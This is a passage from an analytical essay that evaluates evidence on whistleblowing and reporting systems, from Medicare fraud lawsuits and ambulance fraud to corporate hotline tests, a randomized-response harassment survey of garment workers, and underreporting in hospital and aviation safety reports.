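| Kyphoplasty (a spine procedure) | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1,221 million | $7.09 |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

Outlier payments account for 92 percent of the savings. The other three cases together saved about $1.5 billion and produced settlements of just under $1 billion.

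The Botox result is negative because spending rose slightly faster than in the controls after the suit. Whistleblowers alleged that the manufacturer, Allergan, promoted the drug for headaches and told doctors to bill under codes for approved uses. About two months after Allergan settled, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraine, so the suit could hardly deter that use afterward.

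The kyphoplasty case shows why estimates of savings should account for spending on the substitute treatment. Surgeons can safely repair a compressed vertebra without an overnight stay, and Medicare paid between $500 and $2,000 for the outpatient procedure. It paid hospitals between $6,000 and $11,000 when they admitted the patient. After the suit, spending on short hospital stays fell by $539 million relative to the controls, but spending on outpatient spine procedures rose by $258 million. Counting only the fall would have nearly doubled the estimated saving.

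In the admissions case, whistleblowers alleged that hospitals admitted emergency patients who needed only observation. Leder-Luis compared the accused hospitals with random groups of hospitals in states where no hospital had faced such a suit. Inpatient spending at the accused hospitals fell by $1.12 billion relative to those groups. Outpatient spending also fell, by $97 million, although it would probably have risen if the hospitals had treated the same patients without admitting them. Leder-Luis suggests that some hospitals may have treated fewer patients after the suits. If those patients went to other hospitals, Medicare still paid for their care, and part of the combined $1.2 billion decline was not a saving.

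### A loophole that Medicare closed

The $17.46 billion estimate depends on what caused outlier payments to fall. Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each patient, based on the diagnosis, and adds an outlier payment for patients whose care is exceptionally expensive. Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny (2025), in *Turbocharging Profits?*, explain how hospitals exploited this. Medicare estimated the cost of a patient's care by multiplying the hospital's list prices by the ratio of costs to prices in its past accounts. A hospital that raised its prices quickly therefore appeared to have higher costs until Medicare updated the ratio. Leaving aside local adjustments:

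outlier payment = 80% × (estimated cost − threshold − normal payment)

Suppose a hospital charges $60,000 for care that costs it $30,000, a ratio of 0.5. With the 2003 threshold of $33,560 and a normal payment of $10,000, the hospital gets no outlier payment. If it doubles its list price to $120,000 for the same care before Medicare updates the ratio, Medicare estimates the cost at $60,000 and pays the hospital about $13,150 extra.

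A whistleblower sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital chain, over this practice on November 4, 2002. Leder-Luis counts every fall in outlier payments after that date, at all hospitals, as an effect of the lawsuits. But Medicare also took steps in 2003 to deter hospitals from raising prices to increase these payments, according to NCPA's *Hospitals “Turbocharge” Medicare Claims*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Gupta and colleagues treat the loopholes as closed by the start of fiscal 2004, in October 2003. About 49 of the 60 months in Leder-Luis's calculation therefore came after Medicare had changed the rules.

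The synthetic control cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effect of Medicare's new rules. It removes changes that also affect the controls, but the new rules applied only to outlier payments. Leder-Luis notes that the old formula applied before 2004, but none of the checks he reports isolates the effect of replacing it. The first settlement over outlier payments came in December 2004, and Tenet did not settle until June 2006, long after Medicare had changed the rules.

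The table shows the total saving in all four cases if the lawsuits caused only part of the fall in outlier payments.

| Share of the outlier saving due to the lawsuits | Total saving, all four cases | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |
| 50% | $10.2 billion | $5.30 |
| 10% | $3.2 billion | $1.70 |
| 0% | $1.5 billion | $0.80 |

The whistleblowers' effect was probably greater than zero. Gupta and colleagues write that whistleblowers came forward at many of the hospitals and helped press the government to close the loophole. But newspapers also began covering the scandal in late 2002, and Medicare could see that its payments were rising.

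One way to credit the whistleblowers is to estimate how much sooner Medicare acted because of them. Leder-Luis's estimate of the savings averages about $365 million a month over five years. At that rate, the whistleblowers saved about $4.4 billion if they brought the new rules forward by one year. Nobody has measured how much the whistleblowers sped up the rules.

### Growth that never happened

About 70 percent of the estimated $18.9 billion saving comes from spending growth that was projected from the controls but never took place. Outlier payments were about $500 million a month when the whistleblower sued Tenet, and the synthetic control continues their rise at roughly the earlier pace. When Leder-Luis instead assumed that spending in all four cases would have stayed at its average for the year before the suit, the total saving was $5.56 billion.

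Those increases are plausible for a year or two, since hospitals were still learning about the loophole, but five more years of them is harder to believe. Medicare officials were already raising the threshold in response to the rising payments, from $9,700 in 1997 to $33,560 in 2003, without realizing that price increases were causing the rise. The higher threshold made it harder for honest hospitals to qualify for outlier payments when they had very expensive patients. Leder-Luis points out that fraudulent spending cannot grow forever, even without enforcement.

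As a rough check on the estimate, the hospitals that exploited the loophole received about $3 billion in excess payments between 1998 and 2003, by a conservative calculation. The estimated saving of $17.46 billion over the following five years is nearly six times as much. Both figures could be right if many more hospitals were about to exploit the loophole and Medicare would have left it open until late 2007.

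Payments also seem to have recovered after falling by more than half following the suit. If the fall had lasted, it would have saved about $12 billion even if spending would otherwise have stayed flat, roughly twice the $5.56 billion that Leder-Luis found on the same assumption. NCPA reports that the Wall Street Journal still found $2.6 billion in overpayments between 2010 and 2013, which occurred because Medicare had overestimated hospitals' costs.

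### Controls from other years

Shifting a control in time can also make a general payment cut look like deterrence. If Medicare cut payments for every kind of care in 2004, a control that Leder-Luis had shifted forward three years would not show the cut until 2007, so the suspect billing would fall below it in 2004. To address this, he removed the monthly changes that the spending series had in common and reran the analysis. The estimated total rose to $27.6 billion, mostly because the saving on outlier payments grew, although the saving on kyphoplasty shrank.

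A control shifted backward in time might include spending from after the lawsuit, which the lawsuit could have affected. He therefore repeated the analysis using only forward shifts, and the results hardly changed.

Time shifts matter little for the largest case, where most of the weight is on payments to hospitals that treat many low-income patients. Those payments were shifted by only one month. The shifts matter more for kyphoplasty, where the largest control, with 43 percent of the weight, is inpatient rehabilitation spending from almost four years earlier.

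Several of the most important controls later became the subject of fraud cases themselves. Leder-Luis considers this a strength, because a growing fraud that nobody has yet challenged is a good guide to how another would have developed without a challenge. I think this also requires that the two frauds be equally easy for Medicare to stop.

To test whether chance could explain the results, he treated each control as though a whistleblower had sued over it and calculated a false saving. The saving on outlier payments was larger than any of the false ones, but with only five controls, it would have ranked first one time in six by luck alone. For kyphoplasty, 4 of the 30 controls showed a larger fall in inpatient spending than the real case. The evidence on admissions is stronger, since the five largest defendants had larger falls than at least 93 of their 100 comparison groups.

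### Large suits that succeeded

Leder-Luis began with 325 Justice Department press releases about Medicare and whistleblowing. He removed those he could not link to the data and sorted the remaining 170 into 54 groups. He studied groups with more than $100 million in settlements but left out some of them, mostly ones whose suits began before his data did. The largest group he left out, with more than $14 billion in settlements, concerned drug companies' promotion of medicines for unapproved uses, which he could not study because Medicare's drug records start in 2006.

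The four cases represent about 7 percent of the money from health care whistleblower suits. Applying their ratio of almost 10 to 1 to the full $26.47 billion would suggest savings of more than $260 billion. But one case accounts for nearly all of the ratio, and the sample leaves out every suit that recovered nothing. Among the four cases, the saving per dollar of settlement ranges from less than zero to almost $19.

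Leder-Luis calls his estimate a lower bound because it omits general deterrence and any savings after five years. Those omissions do lower the estimate, but if Medicare would have closed the outlier loophole anyway, the estimate also includes savings the lawsuits didn't cause. That could easily raise it by more than the omissions lower it.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Ambulance companies allow a better comparison of lawsuits with rules, because the government introduced the rule in different states at different times. Leder-Luis summarized the results of *Ambulance Taxis* (2025), which he wrote with Eliason, League, McDevitt and Roberts, in a 2026 talk, *Fighting Health Care Fraud*. He gave the talk while on leave to work for a White House anti-fraud task force.

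Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Medicare pays for an ambulance ride to dialysis only if the patient can't travel safely any other way. In the early 2000s, organized crime groups in Philadelphia noticed that nobody was carefully checking whether patients qualified. They offered patients free rides, then coffee and cash. A round trip earned the company about $500, and a dialysis patient needs treatment for life. Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare paid more than 3,000 companies $7.7 billion for 37.5 million rides.

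The five economists studied 26 civil cases, 43 criminal cases and the gradual introduction of a rule that required a physician's approval before Medicare would pay. They compared places before and after each kind of enforcement with places that had not yet had it.

| Enforcement | Effect on payments for rides |
|---|---|
| Civil cases | None |
| Criminal cases | About 20% lower |
| Prior approval | 68% lower, and the fall lasted |

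Patients were no worse off after the rule, which suggests that most of the missing rides had been unnecessary.

Leder-Luis gives two reasons why lawsuits did so little. The government prosecuted only about 100 of the 3,000 companies, and many companies had few assets besides an ambulance. Suppose a company owns $100,000 in assets and has a 3 percent chance of being sued. Even if a court orders it to pay $3 million, the government can collect only the $100,000, so the expected penalty is $3,000. Some owners closed their companies and reopened them under a relative's name. Criminal cases were more effective because a judge can imprison an owner who has no money. Prior approval was more effective still because it stopped the payments to every company at once.

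The design could miss some effects of the civil cases. If a suit in one district also frightened ambulance companies in the others, the comparison districts would improve too, and the measured difference would understate the effect. With 26 cases, the economists might also have missed a modest effect. Neither problem is likely to hide an effect close to 68 percent.

### Hospitals that changed what they did

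Hospitals have buildings, reputations and legitimate patients, so they can't disappear after a settlement. Two other studies suggest that whistleblower lawsuits change how hospitals treat patients.

According to Leder-Luis and Malani, Howard and McCarthy (2021) found that prosecutions under the False Claims Act greatly reduced the medically unnecessary use of implantable defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms.

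*Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (2026), a working paper, examines suits over unnecessary admissions against 8 hospital systems with 205 hospitals, which settled between 2005 and 2017 for $476 million. Howard and Leder-Luis compared 238 million emergency room visits at these hospitals and at others whose admissions had been following a similar trend. According to Leder-Luis's talk, the share of emergency patients admitted by the accused hospitals fell by 3.6 percentage points, or nearly 10 percent. Medicare spent $380 less per patient over the next 90 days. Deaths within 30 days fell slightly, so the hospitals do not seem to have turned away people who needed a bed.

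The newer study estimated that Medicare saved $1.3 billion over five years, or about $2.70 for each dollar of settlement. The earlier study estimated $7.09 for the same kind of fraud. The newer sample includes more hospitals and much more settlement money, but the newer method is also more convincing. It follows spending on each patient after an emergency visit, so a hospital losing patients to a competitor would not count as a saving.

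### Reconciling the estimates

Leder-Luis concludes that civil suits work against large organizations and that regulators should deal with frauds spread across many small ones. The defibrillator and admissions studies support the first claim, and *Ambulance Taxis* supports the second. Outlier payments are weaker evidence for either claim because, although the hospitals were large, the government also changed the rule.

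The studies also measure different things. The ambulance study compares the change in payments in districts with a lawsuit to the change in districts without one. The outlier estimate counts every nationwide change after one date, including changes that would have happened without a suit. If Medicare had tightened the outlier formula in half the states in 2003 and the rest in 2005, researchers could have compared the two groups and removed the effect of the rule.

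The task force's own estimates need the same scrutiny. Leder-Luis reports that Medicare suspended payments to over 1,000 hospices in six months. It identified them partly by looking for companies whose supposedly dying patients had all survived beyond six months. He estimates that the suspensions save more than $1.5 billion a year. This figure depends on how much these companies would have billed if Medicare had kept paying, which nobody can observe.

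None of these studies estimates what would happen without the False Claims Act. Leder-Luis states that he takes the existing system as given and measures only what particular cases achieved within it. Managers of hospitals in a comparison group knew that they could also face a whistleblower suit. If the threat already kept them honest, comparing sued and unsued hospitals would miss that benefit.

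The courts could create a better comparison. If the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that the Constitution forbids qui tam suits while other circuits still allowed them, researchers could track Medicare billing in those three states and in other states. Any rise in suspect billing in the three states would suggest how much fraud the law had been deterring. The test would still be imperfect, because national chains could face suits elsewhere and the Supreme Court might settle the question before providers had time to react.

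## Company hotlines and a factory survey: measuring what people inside already know

Medicare's records reveal a fraud only if it changes a bill. A supervisor who hits a worker, or a buyer who takes a kickback, may leave nothing for an outsider to analyze, even when many coworkers know. The US government also doesn't measure corporate crime rates the way it measures rates of most other crimes, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a law review article. The article instead tracks banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumer complaints and whistleblower complaints to the SEC, all of which rose over about a decade. These are all counts of reports, so the rise need not mean more misconduct.

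Companies have better information about themselves, and so do their employees.

### What companies' own files contain

*The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) examined the confidential records of several large multinational companies and found that each confirmed, on average, more than two cases of misconduct a week. Public enforcement data suggest about one case per major company every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. At two cases a week, a company would confirm about 450 in that time.

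The two sources may cover different kinds of misconduct, so comparing them does not show that regulators catch one case in 450. A company can fire an employee for padding expenses, for example, without any agency investigating. The companies that let Soltes read their files may also keep better records than most. Still, the internal count understates total misconduct, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and an investigator confirmed.

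### Why a busy hotline can be a good sign

Companies learn about some misconduct through hotlines, which are phone lines, web forms or e-mail addresses for reporting concerns. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports from the hotlines of more than 1,000 public US companies, using data from a company that runs such hotlines. They measured how actively each company used its hotline by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. Companies that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for both.

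An earlier version of the paper, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gave the size of the difference. The table compares a company with one whose hotline use was one standard deviation lower, a typical gap between companies.

| Outcome at the company with the busier hotline | Following year | Following three years |
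|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

One explanation is that every large company has problems and a busy hotline brings more of them to managers' attention. Suppose one company has 100 violations a year and employees report 30 of them, while another has 200 and employees report 10. The first company's hotline is three times as busy, but its managers are unaware of 70 violations, while managers at the second are unaware of 190, any of which could end in a lawsuit. Hospital incident reports are ambiguous in the same way, since a high count can mean more incidents or more complete reporting.

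*Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, on the website of the large hotline provider NAVEX, however, describes leadership teams whose stated goal was to have no reports. A company can meet that goal by never telling its employees about the hotline.

The correlation does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Stubben and Welch note that if the severity of a company's problems explained both, companies with more reports should also have more lawsuits, the opposite of what they found. Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation. The companies with active hotlines were more profitable and older, and those with weak governance used their hotlines less. A well-run company might promote its hotline and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as better training for supervisors.

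Companies with more abnormal accruals, a possible sign of manipulated earnings, used their hotlines less. The hotline may have discouraged manipulation, or managers who manipulate earnings may prefer fewer reports.

Lawsuits and fines are also an imperfect outcome measure because they reflect only the misconduct that surfaced. An early report gives managers time to fix a problem or to hide it, and either could reduce lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with active hotlines had more reports to regulators, which is consistent with both explanations.

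*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018) cites NAVEX figures showing that 72 percent of hotline reports in 2016 concerned workplace matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 2 percent accounting and auditing. The correlation could therefore come mostly from employment disputes and be weak evidence about accounting fraud.

A company could run a better test by promoting its hotline at a randomly chosen half of its warehouses and comparing stock losses between the two groups over the next year. Missing stock shows up in an inventory count whether or not anyone reports a theft.

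### Sending test inquiries

A quiet hotline might also be broken. Soltes investigated this by drawing a random sample of 250 companies from the 685 eligible members of two indexes of large and mid-sized US companies. He tried their hotlines and found an obstacle at 49 of the 231 companies he could test, or 21 percent. (The study's figure of 20 percent uses all 250 companies.)

Soltes found 53 obstacles, 43 of them on the web. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to a hotline provider's general page, where an employee could not tell how to reach their own company's form. Two phone lines were disconnected, and e-mails to four addresses bounced. One company accepted "anonymous" e-mails only from its own staff accounts, which identify the sender. At another, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

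The one-in-five figure overstates how often an employee would be unable to report at all. Soltes classed only 16 of the 53 obstacles as serious enough to break a reporting channel, and a company with a broken web form might still have a working phone line. But he couldn't see obstacles inside the companies, such as reports going to an inbox nobody read.

Soltes then sent each company up to four inquiries by web form or e-mail. The first asked whether a city council member, who might later influence zoning decisions, could use the company's parking lot for a school event. The others described a supervisor who wanted to hold back invoices, a co-worker photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who favored employees who drank with a client over one who abstained for religious reasons. He counted an inquiry as a failure if the company closed it without responding or did not respond within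 two weeks.

| Inquiry | Number sent | No timely response | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bribery | 152 | 15 (9.9%) | 5.1 days |
| Financial manipulation | 161 | 12 (7.5%) | 4.1 days |
| Harassment | 164 | 19 (11.6%) | 4.2 days |
| Discrimination | 161 | 18 (11.2%) | 5.3 days |
| All four | 638 | 64 (10.0%) | 4.7 days |

The published version, Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, gives much the same rates.

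A prompt response can still be a poor one. Of the 46 companies that answered the parking lot question without asking for more details, about half approved the request and half told the employee to refuse. Soltes did not reply to requests for more information, partly because of the legal risk of misleading companies, so he could not see how an investigation would have ended. He cites a forensic audit manager at ADT, a home security company that received more than 100 fraud allegations a year through its hotline but did not investigate them adequately before 2014. ADT received more than seven calls over two years about one scheme, which eventually cost it over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

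Test inquiries measure only one step in the process:

chance that misconduct leads to action = chance that an employee tries to report it × chance that the report gets a response × chance that the company then acts

If employees try to report 30 percent of violations, 90 percent of those reports get a response, and the company acts on 60 percent of the reports it responds to, then about 16 percent of violations lead to action. Responding to every report would raise this to only 18 percent, while doubling the share of violations that employees try to report would raise it to 32 percent.

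The tests are cheap, though, and they do not depend on a company's own description of its hotline. Soltes suggests that the FBI run them before prosecutors give a company credit for having a hotline. A regulator could also send test reports to any company, including an AI developer.

Thirty-three of the 250 companies (13 percent) also discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, which can deter employees from trying to report. Companies with a higher predicted risk of weak accounting controls or with more recent violations were more likely to do this. Some may have wanted names because named reports are easier to investigate, but that is unlikely to reassure employees who fear retaliation.

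### Hiding each answer among random ones

To measure misconduct that employees never try to report, researchers have to ask them about it. But an employee who is afraid to complain may also be afraid to tell an interviewer, so the answers may not be honest.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a way to protect workers who report harassment in a survey at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned workers and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey system kept every "yes" but changed 20 percent of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this before asking the questions. If a supervisor saw the records, a worker with a "yes" beside her name could truthfully say that the system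 might have put it there.

The researchers know the flip rate, so they can remove its effect from the total:

observed share of "yes" = prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × flip rate

Rearranging gives:

prevalence = (observed share − flip rate) ÷ (1 − flip rate)

If 28 percent of the recorded answers are "yes" and the system flips 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes", the estimated share of workers who said "yes" is (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10 percent. In a group of 1,000 workers, that means 100 said "yes" and 900 said "no". The system changed 180 of the 900, so it recorded 280 complaints. Only about 36 percent of those are real, so a supervisor who saw one worker's recorded "yes" could not be sure that she had complained.

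This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the system flips each answer independently, the survey needs about 3.5 times as many workers as a direct question answered honestly to estimate a prevalence of 10 percent with the same precision. Boudreau and colleagues fixed the number of flips in advance, at 2 in every 10 consecutive records, which reduced the requirement to about 1.25 times as many workers.

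Fixing the number also weakens the protection. A supervisor who knows that the system selected exactly two records in a team of ten and sees three complaints can conclude that at least one is real.

In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents randomize their own answers. In one version, a worker secretly rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. But a frightened worker who rolls a 1 may still say "no", and the researchers can't tell how often this happens. If everyone does this, only workers with a real complaint say "yes", so saying it is no longer safe. When the system changes the answers instead, there are always some false complaints to conceal the real ones.

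### What the garment workers reported

The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers at two of the company's plants. They excluded 101 interviews because the interviewer who conducted them had not followed the data-entry procedure, and another because the worker was under 18.

| Supervisor's conduct in the past year | Workers who said "yes" when asked directly | Estimate with random recording |
|---|---|---|
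| Threats | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

After adjusting for differences between teams, random recording raised reports of threats by 45 percent, physical harassment by 290 percent and sexual harassment by 271 percent. The last two percentages are imprecise because, of about 400 workers in the comparison group, only about six reported physical harassment and seven sexual harassment. Their increases in percentage points, 4.4 and 4.8, are easier to interpret.

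Boudreau and colleagues also tried having interviewers chat about family and hobbies first and leaving out questions that identified a worker's team. Neither change had a clear effect on its own.

The survey also gives an estimate of how many victims complain to the company. Among workers who reported sexual harassment when asked directly, 68 percent said they had also used one of the factory's complaint channels. These workers made up about 1.9 percent of everyone asked directly. If the true prevalence is 7.7 percent, the company heard from only about a quarter of victims. The same calculation lowers the estimate from 43 to 27 percent for threats and from 52 to 17 percent for physical harassment. The direct survey made the complaint channels look much better than they were because workers who were afraid to complain also stayed silent in the survey. The Pentagon's survey of troops is open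 to the same error.

Grouping answers by team can help a company decide what to do. The researchers estimated that 72 percent of teams had at least one worker whose supervisor had threatened them, and 40 percent had at least one who had experienced sexual harassment. The company could hardly dismiss that many supervisors. In teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment, the chance of a second among the workers surveyed was only 8 percent, so a company that waited for two complaints before investigating would miss most cases.

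### When silence means that threats work

Boudreau and colleagues based their survey on a theory by Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2018), in which a manager can threaten in advance to punish anyone who complains. If the company investigates only when a worker complains, the manager can infer from any investigation that somebody complained. If the threat frightens everyone, nobody complains and the manager never has to carry it out. An inspector would find no complaints and no retaliation, as in a team with a decent manager.

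This is more troubling than ordinary underreporting because the worst managers may have the fewest recorded complaints. Ranking teams by complaints could therefore direct help to the teams that need it least.

The theory's solution is for the company to sometimes investigate teams without a complaint, so that an investigation no longer proves that anyone spoke up. Randomly recording some "no" answers as "yes" does the same for a survey. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 workers dare to say "yes", and the system changes 196 of the other answers to "yes". Only 9 percent of the recorded complaints were then actually made. Each worker is therefore best protected when the fewest people speak up.

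This protection weakens the evidence. At the estimated prevalence of physical harassment, fewer than a quarter of recorded complaints would be real, so it would be unfair to dismiss a supervisor over one. The company could respond with a milder step such as training or closer monitoring. A higher flip rate would protect workers more but make each complaint even less informative. The researchers chose 20 percent partly because workers in pilot interviews considered it meaningful protection and it was easy to explain as one in five.

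### Trust and false accusations

Workers have to believe that the system really changes answers and that nobody keeps the originals, even though the interviewer hears what they say. Boudreau and colleagues think companies can build this trust by having an outside organization survey their workers repeatedly. For a one-off survey by strangers, they suggest that dice may work better because respondents control the randomness.

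Another possibility is that workers responded to reassurance rather than to the random recording. Interviewers told the workers whose answers were randomly recorded that the system made it "safe to report an issue", but the workers who were asked directly did not hear this. If that sentence caused the increase, a company might get the same result by saying it without changing any answers. The reassurance would probably stop working the first time a supervisor identified someone who had complained.

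The formula estimates how many workers meant to answer "yes", which may differ from how many were harassed. Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody falsely accuses a supervisor, because reporting harassment carries a stigma. If they are right, the estimates are a minimum, since some victims probably still said "no". But random recording makes false accusations safer as well as true ones. If 7 percent of workers were victims who said "yes" and another 3 percent lied to hurt a supervisor, the formula would give a prevalence of 10 percent.

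Malicious reports were probably rare in this experiment because the company's managers would see only overall results, so a worker could not get a particular supervisor into trouble. A permanent system that led to action against individual supervisors would give workers more reason to lie and supervisors more reason to intimidate them. Boudreau and colleagues argue that getting people to complain is a necessary first step even if false reports later become a problem.

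The experiment covered two plants of one company whose leaders wanted to hear from their workers. The researchers tried to contact workers by phone, and 63 percent of those they tried completed the survey. They could not reach most of the others, possibly because the company had outdated numbers. They found little sign that supervisors who harassed more people had kept workers from taking part.

Since workers in the same plants received different versions of the survey, the experiment could show how random recording affects answers but not whether it makes supervisors behave better. To measure that deterrence effect, researchers would need to compare whole factories. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a completed project by three of the same researchers that randomly assigned factories in Bangladesh to treatment or comparison groups. They partnered with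 a worker helpline and planned phone surveys at the start, five more over 12 months and a longer one at the end.

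## Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants: judging reports made before harm occurs

Many safety reports concern harm that might happen, whereas the garment workers in Bangladesh described harassment that had already happened. A mechanic reports a cracked bracket, the airline replaces it, and the plane lands safely, as it probably would have done anyway. There is no money to recover, often nobody has broken a rule, and if the report did prevent a crash, no record shows it.

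In principle, the value of such a report is:

harm prevented = (chance of an accident without the report − chance with it) × harm the accident would cause

Suppose the bracket had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash that would kill 150 people, and replacing it removed the whole risk. On average, the report prevented 0.0015 deaths. A thousand such reports a year would prevent one crash a century, so the airline could never tell from its crash record whether the reports were helping.

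Hospitals are an easier place to start because harm there is common enough to count.

### Checking staff reports against patients' records

US hospitals must track harm to patients to take part in Medicare, and they rely heavily on incident reports written by staff. But a patient's record usually contains signs of harm even if no one files a report, so reviewers can count the harmful events in a random sample of records and ask the hospital which of them its staff had reported.

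Reviewers for the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found that 27 percent of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 had been harmed by their care. In half of these cases the harm was serious, meaning that it prolonged the stay, required life-sustaining treatment, or caused permanent disability or death. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), staff had reported only 14 percent of the harm events, although all 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system.

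Administrators said that staff had not thought of 62 percent of all the events as reportable, and that another 25 percent were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Fear was not the main explanation they gave. Administrators may be reluctant to blame fear, but a nurse who regards an infection as a normal risk of surgery won't report it even if she feels safe doing so.

Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even lower share in *Health Affairs*. They reviewed 795 patient records from three US hospitals using the Global Trigger Tool, in which reviewers look for clues such as an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery and read further when they find one. The tool identified 354 harm events, while voluntary reports had identified four.

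### Whether hospitals have improved

The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) compares the two rounds and treats the fall in the share of events missed, from 86 to 49 percent, as a sign of improvement. The table shows what happened to the events in each round and includes details from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

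| Stage | October 2008 patients | October 2018 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Hospital had captured the event | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Unclear whether it had | None listed | 16% |
| Hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

The first capture rate counts incident reports by staff, while the second also counts events that hospitals found through other surveillance. Hospitals most often found the 94 events captured in the later round by reviewing medical records (54 percent) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 percent). Hospitals have probably become better at finding harm, but these figures are not evidence that staff have become more willing to report it.

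Harm did not fall much as capture improved. The share of patients harmed fell by two percentage points, to 25 percent in 2018, and in a sample of 770 patients a drop that small could easily be chance. Capturing an event helps future patients only if the hospital then changes something. In the earlier round, 5 of 293 events, or fewer than 2 percent, led to a policy change. In the later round the known share was about 4 percent, and it would be about 8 percent if the captured events with too little information had led to changes at the same rate as the other 48. Those changes included staff training, whose effects may not last.

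Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm. They were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state systems, but reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm and recommends a common definition. The inspector general's website lists none of the report's four recommendations as implemented. Until hospitals share a definition, a hospital can raise its capture rate by counting fewer events as harm.

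Reviewers of patient records miss harm that nobody wrote down, just as tax examiners miss income that leaves no trace, so the true capture rate may be lower than the estimate. The benchmark also leaves out near misses. If a pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose before the patient receives it, the patient's record contains no harm to find, and the pharmacist's own report may be the only evidence of the error.

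### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The United States built a national system for reporting aviation near misses after a crash in December 1974. A TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

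The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database.

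A reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation by some other route, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if all of these conditions apply:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident;
- the FAA has found no violation by the same person in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

Immunity increases the number of reports, but it also affects which incidents people report. Suppose 1,000 pilots stray from their assigned altitude and another 1,000 nearly fall asleep on approach. Controllers can see the altitude errors on radar, so those pilots have a reason to seek protection, and 400 of them report. Nobody else notices the pilots who nearly fall asleep, and only 20 of them report. The database would make altitude errors look twenty times as common as fatigue.

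NASA warns users of its aviation safety database not to treat the number of reports of a problem as a measure of how common it is. At best, the number gives a minimum, since a problem reported in 300 separate incidents has happened at least 300 times. A rise in reports may follow a new hazard, a new rule that pilots find confusing, or an article reminding them that reporting can bring immunity.

The system's managers point instead to what they do with the reports. When analysts spot a hazard, such as two nearby beacons with similar names or a badly worded chart, they send an alert to the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer. One report can be enough, because the hazard only has to be real. This standard differs from the one tax auditors need, and it explains how an unrepresentative collection of reports can be very useful.

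Alerts are still only an intermediate result. NASA decides how many to send and can't order anyone to act on them. A more informative record would show whether each alert's recipient already knew about the hazard, whether they corrected it, and how long that took.

An airline could also estimate how much its pilots don't report. Flight recorders log every approach that was too fast or too high, so the airline can check how many of those led to a report in its internal system. Outsiders can't do the same with NASA's database, because NASA protects reporters by removing the details that would let anyone match a report to a flight.

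### The fixed-ratio claim

Many safety managers justify collecting near misses with a ratio. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 similar ones causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Managers often draw these numbers as an accident triangle and conclude that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base will reduce the major injuries at the top in proportion.

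The safety engineer Fred Manuele, a prominent critic of the ratio, reported in 2011 that he could not locate the records behind it. The ratio also depends on who reports what. If a company persuades its staff to report twice as many near misses, the ratio doubles to 600 to 1, even if safety has not changed.

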